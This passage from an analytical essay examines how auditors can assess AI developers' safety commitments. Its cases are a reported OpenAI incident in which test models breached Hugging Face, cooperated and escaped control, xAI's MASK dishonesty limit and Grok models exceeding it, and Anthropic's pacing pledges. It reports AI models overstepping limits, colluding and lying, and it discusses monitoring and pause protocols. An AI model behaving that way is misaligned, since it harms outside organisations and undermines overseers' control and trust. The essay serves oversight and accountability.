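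California, which was not among the fifteen, cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its own lawsuit. A nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so the state can pursue it without proving that OpenAI broke a written promise. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

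### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible for the incident, a model it had never planned to release. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The company also introduced stricter isolation and wider monitoring. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A new protocol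 will specify who can pause or end a test, which the framework had left open.

These changes are substantial, and a company that wanted only to look responsible could have made easier ones. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach, so an auditor can't attribute all of them to it.

OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and a monitor often does well on the case that prompted its design. Catching the next unfamiliar problem would be better evidence that the monitoring works.

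### What a quiet record can show

Before July, OpenAI could have pointed to years of releases without a known accident of this kind. Such a record says less about rare disasters than it seems to. Suppose that each release has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster and that the releases are independent. The chance of *n* releases without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent:

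(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

After 50 releases without a disaster, the upper bound on the risk of a disaster per release is about 3/50, or 6 percent. The actual risk may be lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a rate that high, which would be far too high for a catastrophe. To bring the bound down to 0.1 percent, a company would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster.

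In practice, releases are not independent. A company often builds a new model from an earlier one, tests it with the same tools and runs it behind the same safeguards, so a hidden flaw may affect all its releases. If 50 releases amounted to only five independent trials, the exact upper bound would be 45 percent.

Capabilities also rise between releases, so a record of few incidents with weak models is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe. The earlier models may have caused few incidents largely because their capabilities were limited. OpenAI wrote in its framework that "until now, our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models in October 2026.

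This makes it hard to credit a framework with preventing harm. Suppose an auditor thinks a framework is equally likely to be good, leaving a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, or poor, leaving a 5 percent chance. After one quiet year, the probability that it is good rises only from 50 to 51 percent:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

After a disaster, the same calculation gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17 percent. An auditor therefore learns far more from one disaster than from one quiet year. A company can give better evidence of prevention by showing intermediate steps, such as a release it delayed because a test found a problem, or an attack that a safeguard blocked.

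KQED noted in July that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not show that they had avoided incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Axios reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic discovered evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Some incidents may therefore have gone unreported earlier because developers had not looked for them.

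Selective disclosure makes comparisons unfair to the developers that look closely and publish what they find, as it does with trackers of promises. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without the number of tests and a definition of "lost control", nobody can turn that count into a rate or compare it with another company's.

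### Risks missing from the policy

Despite these weaknesses, an incident can reveal a danger that nobody had written down. A reviewer who compares a document with a list, as Coggins and colleagues did with the MIT AI Risk Repository, can find only omissions of dangers already on the list.

OpenAI's framework treats capability tests as a way to find danger. The Hugging Face incident showed that a test could also harm a company that had no part in it. Agents that OpenAI was running separately also began to cooperate, a possibility the framework does not address. A scorer could have given OpenAI full marks for thorough testing without noticing either problem, and a compliance auditor would have found no clause covering them.

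The incident also led OpenAI to ask California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It asked the state to make developers watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it.

An auditor can learn this way without waiting for another break-in. Some of the 80 or more losses of control may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but each could still expose a gap in the policy. The state alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

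## One commitment examined by every method

Outsiders seldom get the records they need to study an incident properly, but they can sometimes check a company against a number it has published. In August 2025, for example, xAI set a limit on how often its models may lie. The methods described so far lead to noticeably different conclusions about that limit.

### The clause and the test behind it

xAI (2025) dated its Risk Management Framework 20 August 2025. In the part on losing control of a model, its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" consist of a single condition, "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI adds that it plans further thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

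MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a set of questions designed to separate lying from being wrong. The tester first asks neutrally to find out what the model believes, then compares this with its answer in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie. For example, a model might say when asked plainly that a product has a known fault, then deny the fault when told to act as the maker's sales assistant. The denial would count as a lie, whereas it would be a mistake if the model had believed the product was sound.

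xAI calculates the rate as the share of all questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. Suppose that a model has consistent beliefs on 80 questions out of 100 and contradicts them on 45. Its dishonesty rate is 45 percent, which meets the limit, although it lied on 56 percent of the questions where it had a settled belief to contradict. A model can also lower its rate by giving evasive answers.

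xAI (2025) kept the clause word for word in the successor to the original document, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 30 December 2025. xAI also states there that the framework complies with SB 53, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) issued another version on 30 June 2026 that uses terminology from the EU's Code of Practice, so a dispute about any release since then has to start from that text.

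### What the text alone shows

The simple word list would miss this clause because its only main verb is "is". A program that also looks for numbers would find it, and a language model would probably label it both specific and firm. A comparison of the August and December versions would show no change in the sentence, although a new law and another sentence on the first page had greatly changed its legal position.

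Scorecards reward a measurable limit like this one, since most companies describe their thresholds in words that nobody can measure. xAI matched Anthropic on risk analysis and evaluation in SaferAI's ratings, despite a much lower total score. But the limit is lenient, since a model that lied on 49 of every 100 questions would meet it.

Hand coding reveals a conflict. Taken alone, the clause gets the code "refuse" for whoever releases models at xAI, because it rules out deploying a system at or above one half. (xAI mentions "risk owners" but does not identify who makes that decision.) But a passage in the last section of the August framework gets the code "allow", because xAI writes that it will "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment and that it is "conceivable" that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

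A close reader has to decide which passage governs. Some of the wording suggests that the limit is one factor among several. xAI introduces the framework as an outline of thresholds it "may utilize", lists MASK as an example of the benchmarks it may use, and reserves the right to revise the list. But an acceptance criterion in risk management ordinarily marks the most risk an organisation will accept, and xAI states no exception to this one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary published shortly after the framework, stresses that the limit is "not conditional on capabilities or use case".

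The second reading is stronger. xAI says it may balance benefits but does not set out a procedure for doing so. Its example is releasing a hacking model to certain trusted parties for defence, which covers a general commercial release only on a generous reading.

The word "system" is also ambiguous, because the same model can behave differently depending on its settings. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a later xAI model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasons before answering and 63 percent when it does not. Only the first rate is within the limit, and xAI's clause does not specify which setting counts.

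### What xAI released

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. It gives the coding model a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, nearly 22 points over the limit.

Gallagher's summary is that xAI considered the threshold not to apply to a model designed for coding. This goes a little beyond what xAI wrote, since the company never mentions the threshold in the card. It writes that it does not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". xAI is arguing that the risk was acceptable, but the framework had already defined what was acceptable.

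The argument is also hard to reconcile with an earlier page of the same card, where xAI acknowledges that customers can use the model for general chat. xAI gives this as its reason for running nearly all the tests it had run on Grok 4, including those for honesty. It then discounts the honesty result on the grounds that most people would not use the model for chat.

Later releases are harder to judge, as the table shows.

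| Model | Reported dishonesty rate | Where the figure comes from | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | xAI's model card | Over |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 47% | Microsoft's catalogue | Under |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 63% | Microsoft's catalogue | Over, if this setting counts |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49%, described as an "honesty rate" | Gallagher | Under, if the description is a slip |

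The Grok 4.1 figure shows why a tracker should copy numbers from the company's own card. Gallagher reports an honesty rate of 49 percent and places it "just below the threshold", which makes sense only if 49 percent is the dishonesty rate. If the model was honest on 49 percent of the questions, it could have lied on anywhere up to 51 percent, because evasive answers count as neither honest nor dishonest. The entry should stay provisional until someone checks it against the card.

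Results close to the 50 percent limit are weak evidence because, on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the score by about 3 points in either direction. A measured 49 percent satisfies the clause, but it doesn't show that the model lies less than half the time.

In April 2026, xAI (2026) tested another model, Grok 4.20, on "a modified version of the MASK dataset". The limit refers to MASK, so a score on the modified version can be compared with the limit only if xAI runs both versions on the same model. There may be good reasons for modifying the test, such as removing faulty questions. SB 53 was in force by April, so whether the modified test still counts as MASK has legal consequences that it did not have the previous August.

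### Who could have enforced it

When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, no outsider could penalise the company for exceeding the limit. The limit has probably been legally binding since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

The change might even apply to the older model. xAI's criterion is "maintaining" a rate below one half, which suggests that it applies for as long as the model is in use. If xAI was still offering Grok Code Fast 1 in January, the state could argue that the company did not meet the criterion on each further day of deployment. xAI could answer that the criterion applies only to the decision to release a model, which it had made months earlier.

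### What an auditor would ask for

Public documents show the score and the release but not what happened between them. A compliance auditor would ask when staff first saw the 71.9 percent score, who approved the release, and for any messages comparing the score with the limit. xAI also says in its framework that it will regularly review its adherence and let employees report breaches anonymously, so the auditor could ask for the review that covered August 2025 and any anonymous reports.

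In its announcement of the model, xAI wrote that it had "quietly released" the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic" and had deployed several versions while it collected feedback. The honesty test in the card used the final version. Customers were already using the earlier versions, so an auditor would want those scores too, if anyone measured them.

These records could change the verdict. A dated memo showing that a responsible manager weighed the score against the model's benefits would support xAI's best defence, which is that the limit was one factor among several. If nobody at xAI mentioned the limit before the release, the company could hardly claim to have weighed it.

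### Whether the number matters

The outcome question is whether a model that scores badly on MASK does more harm. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", so meeting the limit would be poor evidence of safety. xAI claims only that a tendency to deceive may raise the overall risk of losing control.

xAI's explanation for the high score gives the critics some support. The company suspects that its safety training was partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. A model trained in this way will tend to go along with an instruction to say something false. That is a real fault, but it is a different one from deceiving its developer on its own initiative.

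Gallagher says loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a coding agent, which can act, than with a chatbot. That is plausible, but the 71.9 percent does not measure this danger, because xAI ran the honesty test through a plain connection to the model, without the software that lets it edit files and run programs. Neither xAI's reassurance nor its critics' alarm is therefore based on evidence about how honestly the model behaved while coding. xAI could presumably have tested honesty with such software, since it used it to test for dangerous capabilities.

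An outcome auditor could collect that evidence directly by sampling coding sessions and comparing the model's reports of its work with what it had done. An agent that reports passing tests it never ran has materially deceived its user. If models with higher MASK rates also made more false reports, the benchmark would be a useful warning of such deception. Four or five models would be too few to establish this relationship, so several companies would have to pool their results.

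The auditor should also consider how training could affect the MASK score. According to the Grok 4.20 card, xAI penalises undesirable behaviour during training, sometimes in environments designed to provoke it. If those environments resemble MASK, a model's score could improve much more than its honesty in other situations.

### A procedure in six steps

The xAI case suggests an order for using the methods. Each step narrows the work that follows, and an auditor can stop early if a sentence fails a step.

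1. **Isolate the promise.** Text-as-data analysis finds candidate sentences in a long document. A person then copies the exact words, with the version and date.
2. **Name the actor and the trigger.** Hand coding serves this step. If the text does not identify who must act, or when, the sentence is only a statement and the search can end here.
3. **Search for exceptions and amendment powers.** This takes close reading of the whole document, its definitions and any companion policy. If two readings survive, keep both.
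4. **Find the enforcer.** Legal analysis shows whether anyone outside management can act on a breach. If nobody can, the sentence is a commitment but not a binding provision.
5. **State what evidence would show a breach.** Write this down for each surviving reading before looking at the company's conduct, so that the standard can't drift towards the result.
6. **Look for that evidence.** Trackers cover public conduct, compliance audits cover internal records, and incident studies sometimes expose what both have missed.

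Scorecards are most useful before the first step, for choosing which companies and subjects to examine this closely. An outcome audit comes after the last step, because a commitment may protect no one even if the company keeps it.

Many apparent disagreements between methods arise because the methods measure different things. A scorecard can correctly give xAI credit for setting a measurable limit while a tracker correctly records that the company exceeded it. The auditor should report the two findings separately.

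Other disagreements are real, and the auditor should usually accept the finding of the method that used more of the relevant evidence. A close reading that includes the commitment's exceptions overrides a computer's label for one sentence. Internal records override a tracker's guess about what a company did, but only if the auditor could choose which records to see and was free to publish the result.

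If careful readers still disagree about the meaning, the auditor should work out the consequences of each reading. If xAI's limit was a rule, the company broke it within about a week. If the limit was only one factor to weigh, xAI may have broken nothing, but it also had not promised to keep models above the limit off the market, and it should lose the credit that scorecards gave it for a firm threshold. Since the first reading fits the text better and the company does not dispute the score, the auditor should enter "missed" for Grok Code Fast 1, with a note about the passage on balancing benefits.

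### A pledge from November 2026

The procedure also works on a promise too recent to have a record. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He also announced a waiting period before the company uses new frontier models to help build their successors. Amodei calls these steps "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time.

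| Step | The delay | The waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Pretraining moves from November to January, "at least six weeks" | For 14 days after training, no use of the model for capabilities research |
| Actor and trigger | Anthropic, for its next model | Anthropic, for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" |
| Exceptions and amendments | Smaller-scale research continues | Safety research may continue if the model is judged safe for internal use; the wait is "an experiment" |
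| Enforcer | None for starting early | None for using a model early |
| Evidence of a breach | Records of a full pretraining run before January | Logs showing capabilities work on the model within 14 days |

The delay announcement, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), mostly reports a decision Anthropic had already made. The part about the future is conditional: Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Nobody outside the company can say what would satisfy it, so a decision to start in January could not breach this part of the pledge.

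The waiting period is the firmer promise of the two. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing "we will not apply that model" to such research, which specifies an actor, an act and a period. The promise is weaker in its terms, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training has ended, which is not obvious for a model that goes through several stages. Anthropic also has to separate capabilities research from safety research, and some work serves both. *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

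Nobody can enforce either step directly, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements could cover a false claim about the delay. However, the ban concerns risk from frontier models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released this year took less than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations in a single training run. Anthropic could therefore dispute whether the ban covers claims about a particular model.

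Evidence about the delay is hard to find because outsiders haven't seen the plan that it would have changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an insider would expose a fake pause. An insider might, but an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of a whistleblower as confirmation that the pause was real.

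Four days after the essay, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. 凤凰网 reports that the chart includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one is markedly more capable than any model Anthropic has released. This doesn't settle the question, because it is equally consistent with the commenter's suspicion that a pretraining run had just ended and with Amodei's account that the next run was due to begin in November and didn't.

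The best evidence would come from an evaluator with inside access. METR could compare Anthropic's earlier training schedule with the company's records, and check the usage logs for the first 14 days of the next frontier model. Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle than it was when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because reporting that the company observed the waiting period would not reveal any research methods.

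Even full compliance with the pretraining delay might achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He projects that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a legal requirement would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the 14-day wait is worth more than the more conspicuous pretraining delay.

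However, Amodei said the delay had a different purpose, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. An outcome audit should judge the delay by those aims. Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moving over 100 employees to safety and security work. Both figures measure effort, and without knowing how serious the issues were, an auditor cannot tell whether the weights are now much harder to steal. A test by outside attackers before and after the delay would have been far more informative.
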